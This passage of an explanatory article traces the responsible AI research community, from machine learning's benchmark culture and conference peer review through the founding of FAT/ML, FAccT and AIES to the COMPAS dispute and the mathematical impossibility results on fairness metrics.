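# Responsible AI as a research community: its history, its critiques of machine learning and its influence on the field

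## What is responsible AI research, and what does it object to?

Responsible AI researchers study how artificial intelligence affects the people who use it or are subject to its decisions, and look for ways to make AI systems fair, accountable, safe and good for society. Computer scientists do much of the work, alongside lawyers, philosophers and sociologists. They ask, for example, whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, or who is accountable when an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan. Since 2018 they have had two conferences of their own, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

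Most of the systems that responsible AI researchers study come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of these researchers build tools for their colleagues in machine learning. Others criticize the profession as well as the technology, arguing that their colleagues reward one another for the wrong things.

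### One community, several names

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for technical and social efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for the benefit of society. They include two communities that often disagree. People in AI ethics mostly study injustice and harm that AI systems already cause, while people in AI safety mostly try to prevent risks from increasingly capable systems. The two compete for money and public attention, and governments and firms take their idea of "responsible" from whichever one they listen to. For critiques of machine learning, the relevant sense is the narrower one, the community around FAccT and AIES. That community is not large. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 942 papers at FAccT and 833 at AIES from the first conferences up to July 2025.

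The term "responsible AI" overlaps with several others, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish in *Responsible AI*. In their account, explainable AI concerns systems whose decisions a person can follow. Trustworthy AI emphasizes security, safety, fairness and privacy, and the institutions and hardware that protect them. AI ethics is broader and includes what governments and the public expect of the technology. Responsible AI is the attempt to put such principles into practice. Several research groups have also worked under the label FATE, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

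Zhang and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on any of these definitions, and in their own data the choice greatly affects which work counts as responsible AI research. They searched the titles and keywords of AI literature since 2015 for words such as "fair", "privacy", "security" and "reliable", and ended up with 17,799 articles. Only 380 of them used the phrase "responsible AI". The larger set concentrates heavily on privacy and security, and many of its authors were probably doing ordinary technical work and didn't see themselves as part of an ethics community. The smaller set mixes computer science with the humanities and social sciences, and leading Western universities and technology companies are central to it.

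### Machine learning as a profession

A machine learning researcher's record is mainly a list of conference papers, rather than the journal articles that count in most sciences. The most important papers are those at three large general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. "Mainstream machine learning" means the research that appears at these conferences and in company laboratories. Its practitioners judge this research mostly by measured performance. An accepted paper helps a student finish a doctorate and find a job. People deciding on promotions and grants then use the paper's citations, the references later papers make to it, as a rough measure of its influence.

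The number of papers competing for a place at NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 (*The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem*, 2025) to 30,709 in 2026 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026). About three reviewers read and score each paper, a more senior researcher weighs the scores, and roughly a quarter of the papers get in. The reviewers are other researchers, either unpaid volunteers or authors who must review because they submitted a paper. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that even the most careful reviewers have only a few weeks. At ICLR in 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, 2026).

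Peer reviewers' verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS organisers gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that whether a paper near the cut-off is accepted depends largely on which reviewers it is assigned.

A past acceptance has become a credential. ICLR's rules for 2027 allow only one submission from authors who have never published at a major venue, on their own or through a co-author. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* explains that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author on the list of reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule and found that authors new to the field made up about 29% of the pool but led 76% of the blocked papers. The blocked papers were about as good as those the rule let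 through, but this result is weaker evidence than the first because it partly follows from the model's assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else.

Reviewers are often in a hurry, and a score is quicker to check than an idea, which is probably one reason scores have become so important. The best score so far on a given test is called the "state of the art", and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) borrows the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method must beat it. Setting a new best score also brings citations, because later authors have to compare their methods with the one that set it.

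How chasing record scores affects the choice of research topics is debatable, but ethicists are not the only ones who object to it. The sociologists Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that if only a record score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), a paper from within the field, makes a similar case against marginal gains. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, add that chasing records crowds out cooperation and work with other disciplines. They also feared that it would raise unrealistic expectations and bring on another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, though the submission figures for 2026 show no sign of one.

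Company laboratories now play a large part in this. Their researchers publish at the same conferences and compete on the same tests, and the companies also use the scores in marketing. When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and announced state-of-the-art results on 30 (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). Company heads also cite scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 college-level questions, when they address investors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

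### How a benchmark works

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that represents some task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted as the common way to compare methods. Orr and Kang describe this adoption as informal. A team tests its system on whatever dataset is available, the paper does well, and later teams have to use the same data to show that they have improved on it. By then, the dataset's many citations look like proof that it is sound.

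Freiesleben and Zezulka use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, to show the working parts. First comes a problem: given a small grey image, say which digit from 0 to 9 it shows. The makers of the benchmark then divide their images, each with its correct answer (the "label"), into a training set and an evaluation set. Researchers may do what they like with the training set. When a model is ready they run it on the evaluation set and compute its error with a fixed metric:

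R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and n is the number of evaluation images. The function ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. For digits it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the formula gives the share of images the model got wrong. The last part is the leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, which researchers regard as solved.

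Strictly, such a score estimates how often the model would err on new images of the same kind. Even that holds only if nobody used the evaluation images to build the model, the images are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. A claim that the model can "read handwriting", let alone "see", needs further argument that the test measures that ability, a property psychologists call construct validity.

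### The Common Task Framework

The idea of a shared test is older than machine learning's success. In the early 1960s, each laboratory tested its character-recognition method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Laboratories, then asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and transferred the resulting 1,800 characters to punch cards. Orr and Kang report that when the two tried a rival method on the new cards, it got 19.6% accuracy, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported. The new characters may have been harder, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had cheated, but nobody could have seen it without common data. Highleyman mailed copies to other laboratories for the cost of reproduction and shipping, and warned that a proper standard ought to be better thought out than this one.

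The method became established only after a crisis of trust. John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the United States government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to a scientific journal, writing that "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". Mark Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage than the report in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), his obituary of the engineer who did most to answer Pierce.

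In the passages that Liberman quotes, Pierce scorned builders of elaborate systems that did very little, or failed in ways that taught nobody anything, and he wanted more basic science before any more engineering. Raji and colleagues, following a later retelling, instead present him as objecting to glamorous theory in place of actual performance. The answer that eventually satisfied the funders dealt with his complaint without requiring the basic science he wanted. Researchers would have to show that their error rate was falling on a test fixed in advance, but would not have to explain how language works.

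Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had worked this way since the 1970s, using an automatic score to compare statistical methods of speech recognition on fixed training and test material. In the mid-1980s Jelinek began looking for partners to share the cost of resources such as dictionaries and parallel texts, and in 1989 IBM gave away its aligned English and French records of the Canadian parliament. By then Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in 1986, had adopted the approach and turned it into a contest between laboratories. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, doubt that any other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

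This arrangement later became known as the Common Task Framework. It requires public training data, enrolled competitors who all try to derive a prediction rule from that data, and a referee who scores their rules on test data they have not seen. For DARPA, the referee was NIST, the government's standards institute. Researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel like they were back in kindergarten. But they had once gotten experimental results only about twice a year, and soon they were scoring their own systems every hour.

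Liberman's account of what followed makes a strong case for benchmarks. Outsiders could take part because the task and data were already prepared. Sponsors could see steady progress, and they kept funding the work for decades before it led to a product. Small improvements eventually made speech recognition and machine translation good enough for many uses, without a major breakthrough. Liberman was writing in admiration of a colleague, but critics of benchmarks do not dispute the main points of his account, and Raji and colleagues explicitly accept that such tests are useful.

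Machine-learning researchers adopted the same practice in the late 1980s. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, credits the graduate student David Aha, who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and DARPA's TIMIT collection of recorded speech. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix applied the idea in a public contest with a leaderboard. It released 100 million customer ratings and offered a million dollars to whoever could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people took part, and the winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and because the company had meanwhile moved into streaming and cared more about what people watched than about how they rated it.

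### The objections

Few people in responsible AI deny that this machinery produced capable systems. Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts all of the critics' technical and ethical charges, but argues that benchmarks still drove the field forward and that someone should find out why. The disagreement is over what the machinery leaves out, and critics have four main complaints.

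Responsible AI researchers object that the machine learning field prizes performance and seldom asks who needs a system or whom it might hurt. They also say the field measures progress badly, because it treats a score on one finite and rather arbitrary dataset as a measure of something as broad as understanding language. The gains go disproportionately to large companies with the resources to top the leaderboards, while poorly paid data workers and the people whom the data misrepresents bear much of the harm. When a system harms someone, that person can rarely hold anyone accountable, whether the dataset's makers, the paper's authors or the company that sold the product.

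## How did responsible AI become a research field?

Most of these objections are older than responsible AI as a field. Computer scientists and philosophers had been warning since the 1970s that computers could treat people unfairly or take over decisions that humans should make. They mostly worked alone or in their spare time, because no large conference focused on these questions and few universities or companies hired people to study them.

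### The forerunners

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became a critic of AI because of a program he had written. ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks back into questions, and Weizenbaum was dismayed that people confided in it even when they knew how simple it was. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions need human judgement and that people should not hand them to a computer, however capable it becomes.

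Worried computer professionals in California began meeting in 1981 and incorporated as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1983, according to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records, 1980-2004*. Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* traces the group to opposition to two American military programmes: the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to use AI in war, and the "Star Wars" missile shield. CPSR later took up privacy and software design. Local chapters set much of its agenda, and several of today's internet watchdog groups began inside it. But it was mainly a campaigning group, and its members earned their living elsewhere. They dissolved it in May 2013, a year and a half before the workshop that FAccT grew out of.

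Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought the discussion to everyday software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society, for instance when designers build their own prejudices into a program. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. A travel agent's screen, for example, has room for only a few flights, so whichever airline the software lists first gets more bookings. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users differ from the people the designers had in mind, so laboratory tests can miss it. They wanted freedom from bias to count as a measure of a system's quality, alongside accuracy, reliability and efficiency.

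Friedman's work in the 1990s also led to a method called value-sensitive design. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes how designers move back and forth between working out which values are at stake, studying the people affected and changing the technology accordingly.

Philip Agre, who received his doctorate from MIT's AI laboratory in 1988, tried to change AI from the inside and found it very difficult. He described the attempt in a 1997 essay, after leaving for the social sciences. When he was a student, AI researchers generally assumed that people act by making a plan in their heads and carrying it out. Agre came to doubt this after spending a couple of years writing down exactly how he did things like washing the dishes, and he turned to philosophy and sociology for words to describe what he had noticed. His colleagues had little use for those words. In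 his experience, the only criticism they accepted was a program that did better than theirs on some problem.

Agre's fellow student David Chapman, with some help from Agre, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to whatever was on the screen, without planning ahead. Many researchers cited the paper about it, though Agre suspected that this was partly because the military had become interested in battlefield robots. Agre also found that AI's vocabulary was so flexible that colleagues could describe almost any alternative in the old terms and conclude that it was nothing new. He admitted that they were partly right, because Pengi had inherited some of the assumptions he meant to reject. He advised later critics to keep building systems and to treat the failures as clues to what the field had got wrong, an approach he called "critical technical practice".

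Agre's account is only one man's, but it explains much of what came later. Critics who have to publish at a field's own conferences must satisfy reviewers who judge work by that field's standards. Agre also noted that AI's critics had never formed a school of their own, so they had nowhere else to publish as a group.

### A workshop at a machine-learning conference

By 2014, machine learning was helping companies and governments make decisions about people's jobs, loans and medical care. Early that year, President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data". The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and recommended more research and technical expertise to prevent this.

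On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of data, held a one-day workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, soon known as FAT/ML. It took place in Montreal as part of NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. Hardt and Barocas presented the subject as one of growing public anxiety, and they wrote the workshop's questions for the conference's attendees. The questions in NeurIPS's listing include how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and how to test whether an existing system complies with a policy. Machine-learning researchers could recognise these as the kind of problem they worked on, and the wording encouraged them to look for mathematical answers, which they soon did.

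The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on the closing panel and described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz presented an experiment in which he and Anupam Datta created fake Google users who differed only in their stated sex. Google showed the male users many more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. O'Neil wondered how much such a result proves, because Google keeps changing its system and the same test might give a different result an hour later. Other speakers described work with civil rights groups in Washington and an encrypted record that could prove an agency had applied the same procedure to everyone.

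O'Neil was delighted that lawyers, computer scientists and policy people were finally in one room. She wrote that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was paying attention to them, as far as she knew. Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper was already 15 years old. O'Neil, a data scientist, had evidently missed the older work despite her interest, which suggests that the new community owed more to alarm about big data than to any direct influence from CPSR or Agre.

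FAT/ML became an annual event, and other researchers started similar workshops on recommender systems, language technology and data transparency. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants, and the debate that followed brought many more researchers into the field.

### Conferences of their own

Workshop papers usually do much less for a computer scientist's career than papers at a major conference, and lawyers and sociologists had little reason to attend a machine-learning conference. The organisers of FAT/ML and related workshops therefore jointly started a new conference called FAT*. The asterisk, pronounced "star", is a programmer's wildcard and stood for the different endings of the workshops' names.

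The first FAT* took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. According to FAccT's announcement, the event would have over 450 attendees but only 17 peer-reviewed papers. A legal philosopher gave one of the two keynote lectures. The committee gave one prize to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair, and another to a case study of software that helps an American county screen reports of child abuse. Google and Facebook were among the funders, and their involvement later caused disputes.

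Benthall, who attended the conference, called it a success in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* but complained that too many papers turned ethics into mathematics. He noted that few of them criticised the big technology companies directly, and that many dealt with software used by local government instead. Attendees also disagreed about *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of errors in commercial face analysis. Some were pleased that companies had improved their products in response, while others disliked the thought of having helped to perfect a surveillance tool. Benthall suggested adding a J for "justice" to the conference's name.

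AIES began the same month in New Orleans, alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It too was interdisciplinary from the start, and AAAI (2026) describes a rule that its programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences and philosophy. The ninth AIES met in Malmö in October 2026, with papers on subjects as different as semiconductor manufacturing and AI companions.

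FAT* joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019. That January, its leaders adopted a strategic plan that is the clearest statement of what they wanted from a separate venue. Under the plan (FAccT, 2019), the conference aims to be a "home" for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines, and to be "not beholden to anyone" in its governance. It welcomes almost any method but excludes work on "purely hypothetical" problems, a rule that also kept out much of what AI safety researchers were doing at the time. The last of the plan's eight goals is to "avoid being an island" by having the community and the rest of computer science engage with each other's work, so the leaders evidently recognized that isolation was the main danger of a separate venue.

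The organisers kept adjusting the conference to suit people who weren't computer scientists. For the 2020 meeting in Barcelona, they added a track for the social sciences and humanities. A member of that track's committee, in a message to internet researchers titled *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, presented it as a response to scholars who thought that fairness needed more than "a computational tweak". Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, described another addition, a set of sessions called CRAFT in which people from different professions could question the field's assumptions. The organisers renamed the conference FAccT immediately after the meeting, presumably because "fat" is also an insult.

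Conferences gave critics a place to publish but did not pay them, and some found work at new research institutes outside the companies. The sociologist danah boyd, who worked at Microsoft Research, founded Data & Society in New York in 2014, the year of the first FAT/ML workshop. Kate Crawford, also of Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker of Google opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a research paper. All four founders worked or had worked at Microsoft or Google, the kind of company their institutes were meant to scrutinise. The institutes could employ people with unusual mixtures of skills and write for governments and the public as well as for other academics. They also had close ties to the conferences; dblp's *ACM Conference on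 Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* lists boyd as one of the two editors of the 2019 FAT* proceedings.

### What separation gained and cost

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, give the best early picture of what the founders had built. They read and classified 224 papers from the first four conferences and sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 replied, so the answers show what people complained about but not how common each complaint was. The team acknowledges that most of its members, including Laufer, had academic ties to the conference or sympathy for it.

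The separate venue attracted other disciplines. About 61% of the papers came broadly from science and engineering and about 30% from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and the share of legal, social and ethical work grew over the four years. Respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other fields. That mixture would have been hard to get through peer review at a machine-learning conference. FAccT's chairs were still making this point in their announcement for 2026, noting that interdisciplinary research is difficult to place in top venues.

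The subject matter changed less than the list of authors. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, while accountability and transparency, the other two words in the conference's name, came up in 26% each. Most of the work on fairness dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and the work on accountability included little on regulation or how to enforce it. Although the founders had left the machine-learning conferences, most of the topics still came from machine learning, and one respondent could not remember a FAccT paper unrelated to it.

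Reviewing across disciplines was also difficult. Respondents gave an average rating of only 3.11 when asked how the mixture of backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review. Several wanted separate pools of reviewers for each discipline, but another objected that this would restore the divisions FAccT was supposed to remove. Some engineers felt despised. One respondent had often heard people "speak with true disdain towards engineers", and another asked whether members wanted to do things or just complain about them. None of the 54 people who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

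Respondents also worried that the conference might "isolate" people who care about values from the main technical community, and that junior researchers were taking a risk by associating with it. The isolation, which the strategic plan had warned about, is the concern that matters most for FAccT's influence on machine learning. We can't tell from the questionnaire whether it happened, because Laufer and colleagues wrote only to people already involved in FAccT. They would have missed a machine-learning researcher who stopped thinking about ethics once there was a separate conference for it.

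Others found the conference too American in its assumptions. The organisers have since held it in Seoul, Rio de Janeiro and Athens, but some researchers couldn't travel to Athens in 2025 and presented their papers at a companion meeting in New York instead. One discussion there was about how to continue such research after cuts to federal funding. Members have also had some say in how their leaders run the conference. For *'Taking Stock at FAccT'*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) held a session at the conference and then an online poll in which people proposed statements about its future and voted on one another's. They turned the results into a report for the leadership.

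### FAccT in 2026

FAccT is now large enough to have some of the same problems as the conferences its founders left. It received 725 papers in 2024 and 812 in 2025, according to FAccT (2025), and 985 in 2026. NeurIPS received about thirty times as many in 2026, but FAccT has far fewer people to call on. FAccT (2026), the programme chairs' account of the process, reports 640 reviewers, down from almost 700 the year before, even though the chairs had required authors to volunteer. The chairs rejected 52 papers for breaking the submission rules, and the remaining 933 needed three reviews each. That came to 4.4 papers per reviewer, about the same as at ICLR. Some reviewers stopped responding, so the chairs had to find emergency replacements, and some of the reviews they received were too thin to be useful.

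In the same year, the chairs added a round of revision, which made reviewing more work. Conference authors usually get a few days to write a rebuttal, but the chairs thought that this seldom changes a reviewer's mind. They thought reviewers would find a correction more convincing than a promise to make one, especially when a reviewer from another discipline has misunderstood the paper. After the first reviews, they accepted 109 papers and invited revisions of 304 others. Authors had three and a half weeks and one extra page for the revision, and the same reviewers then had a little over a week to judge the new version.

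The chairs accepted 216 of the revised papers, which brought the total to 325, or 33% of all submissions, compared with 26.8% in 2025. They attribute the increase to both the revisions and the quality of the submissions. Their figures don't show how much each contributed, but two-thirds of the accepted papers had been revised, so the new revision round probably accounts for much of the increase. The round also caused some bitterness, because some authors made every change the reviewers requested and were still rejected. The chairs defend these rejections by saying that a requested change can make a paper worse or expose an existing flaw.

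The accepted papers also show what the community now works on. Authors chose their main focus area from six options, which FAccT's call for papers defines roughly as follows.

| Focus area | Typical work | Accepted papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | Audits, measurements of harm, studies of metrics | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | How people use and perceive systems | 78 |
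| Power and practice | History, sociology and anthropology of computing | 40 |
| System development and deployment | Building fairer, safer or more private systems | 32 |
| Law and policy | Regulation and legal doctrine | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | Moral and political philosophy | 30 |

Evaluation is the largest area, with over a third of the papers. Members seem to spend less of their effort on defining fairness than in the early years and more on testing particular systems, although an exact comparison is impossible because Laufer and colleagues used different categories for that period. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also test systems, but usually to find out which is best, while an auditor wants to know whom a system fails. Only about a tenth of the papers are mainly about building anything.

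NeurIPS has meanwhile made more room for work that does not introduce a new method. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks and for position papers, which argue for a point of view. A researcher with a criticism of machine learning now has more places to send it than Agre did, and FAccT has to compete for some of those papers.

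AI-written text has become a problem for FAccT as well. Under ACM's rules at the time of the 2026 deadline, authors could not use a language model to write their text, though they could use one for tasks such as correcting grammar if they acknowledged it. FAccT also introduced a compulsory statement on the use of generative AI. Some reviewers nevertheless suspected undisclosed use, and policing the rule took time they could have spent on the paper's argument. The chairs had no systematic procedure for dealing with these suspicions. They have asked their successors to write one, saying that "the bar is high" for a conference devoted to the social effects of such systems.

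## Why did fairness become a mathematical problem, and what did that leave out?

Most fairness papers at the early FAccT conferences compared how a system treated different social groups. This requires choosing among many statistics that could be calculated for each group. The 2016 dispute over COMPAS made that choice famous, because the two sides calculated different statistics from the same court records and came to opposite conclusions.

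### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The company Northpointe built it around 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None is about race, but Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan admitted that leaving out everything correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

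ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Its article on the results, *Machine Bias*, opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who is white, had shoplifted some tools and already served five years for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden 8 and Prater 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. A journalist could find a pair like this in almost any large set of predictions, so ProPublica's argument rests on the totals in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. In the table, "reoffended" means a new arrest and "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

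| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend. COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants in this group as higher risk (805 of 1,795), compared with 23% of the white defendants (349 of 1,488). Statisticians call this share the false positive rate. Among the people who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk, and these errors are called false negatives. Even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

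*Response to ProPublica*, from Northpointe's parent firm equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company looked at the people COMPAS had rated as higher risk. Among them, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. This share is the positive predictive value, and a tool has "predictive parity" if the value is equal across groups. Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses included people with less than two years of records. ProPublica's *technical response to northpointe* defends including them because the analysis used a method that takes time into account.

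Both sides had counted correctly, but they divided the same counts by different totals, and this mattered more to the dispute than the sample did. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who sees only the score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend.

### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates if one group reoffends more often than the other. The proof needs four quantities for each group:

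- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high risk. For every correct high rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

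FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (base rate 50%) | 400 (base rate 40%) |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (60% of them) | 300 | 240 |
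| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 | 160 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

The base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable. But the formula doesn't justify the whole gap. If COMPAS had missed only 28% of white reoffenders, as it did with Black ones, and kept its actual PPV, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32%. That is well above the actual 23%, but still well below the 45% for Black defendants. The rest of the gap came from COMPAS missing more white reoffenders, which was the other half of ProPublica's complaint.

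A court could choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. At least in some cases, she prefers to give up exact predictive parity, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. But then "high risk" would mean something different for each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same rating differently depending on their group.

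Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They set three conditions. The probabilities should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

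A short version of the argument uses averages. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate of reoffending, p. If reoffenders have an average score of x and non-reoffenders an average of y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on software, so Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that people who estimate risk face the same conflict.

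The theorems don't settle which condition matters most. *Machine Bias* made equal false positive rates famous, but *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using them as a measure of fairness. The formula gives this view some support, because a group's false positive rate can be higher just because its base rate is higher, even if people with identical records always get identical scores. But unequal rates still have consequences for defendants. If a high rating added two years to a sentence, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would have served about five months more on average than white defendants who did not.

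Both theorems also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Chouldechova warns that an arrest is not the same as a crime, since American police at the time solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates are wrong, and any fairness check based on them may be misleading.

### Why machine-learning researchers took it up

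Reviewers at a machine-learning conference can check a proof, but they have no obvious way to judge whether a company's product is racist. The theorems also left many familiar kinds of problem to work on, such as how much accuracy a classifier loses when its error rates must be equal across groups. In 2016, Hardt, who had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop, and two colleagues published a NeurIPS paper on how to equalise those rates. ProPublica had put its COMPAS data online, so anyone with a new method could test it and compare results. Agre had complained that AI researchers accepted criticism only in the form of a better program, and fairness researchers could now offer it in that form.

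By the end of the decade, the subject was no longer marginal. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) counted more than twenty workshops and conferences on fairness and related topics in five years, in machine learning and in mechanism design, the study of rules for markets and other allocations. The theorems probably explain only part of this growth, because the workshops began before them and the COMPAS headlines would have attracted researchers anyway. The questionnaire by Laufer and colleagues suggests that mathematical work had prestige even among people who doubted its usefulness. Respondents rated algorithm development fairly high for intellectual merit, but noticeably lower for benefit to society and priority for future research.

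### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) considered most individual papers on fair machine learning excellent on their own terms, but objected to the method the papers shared. Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. But fairness, they argued, is a property of a whole court or hiring process, and the software is only one component. They described five "traps" that researchers fall into when they forget this.

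The framing trap is to stop the analysis at the model's output. A defendant cares about the judge's decision to grant release, set bail or order detention. The makers of a risk tool might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if the court uses certain cut-offs. That guarantee may fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time, and it may be worthless if they overrule the tool more readily for one group.

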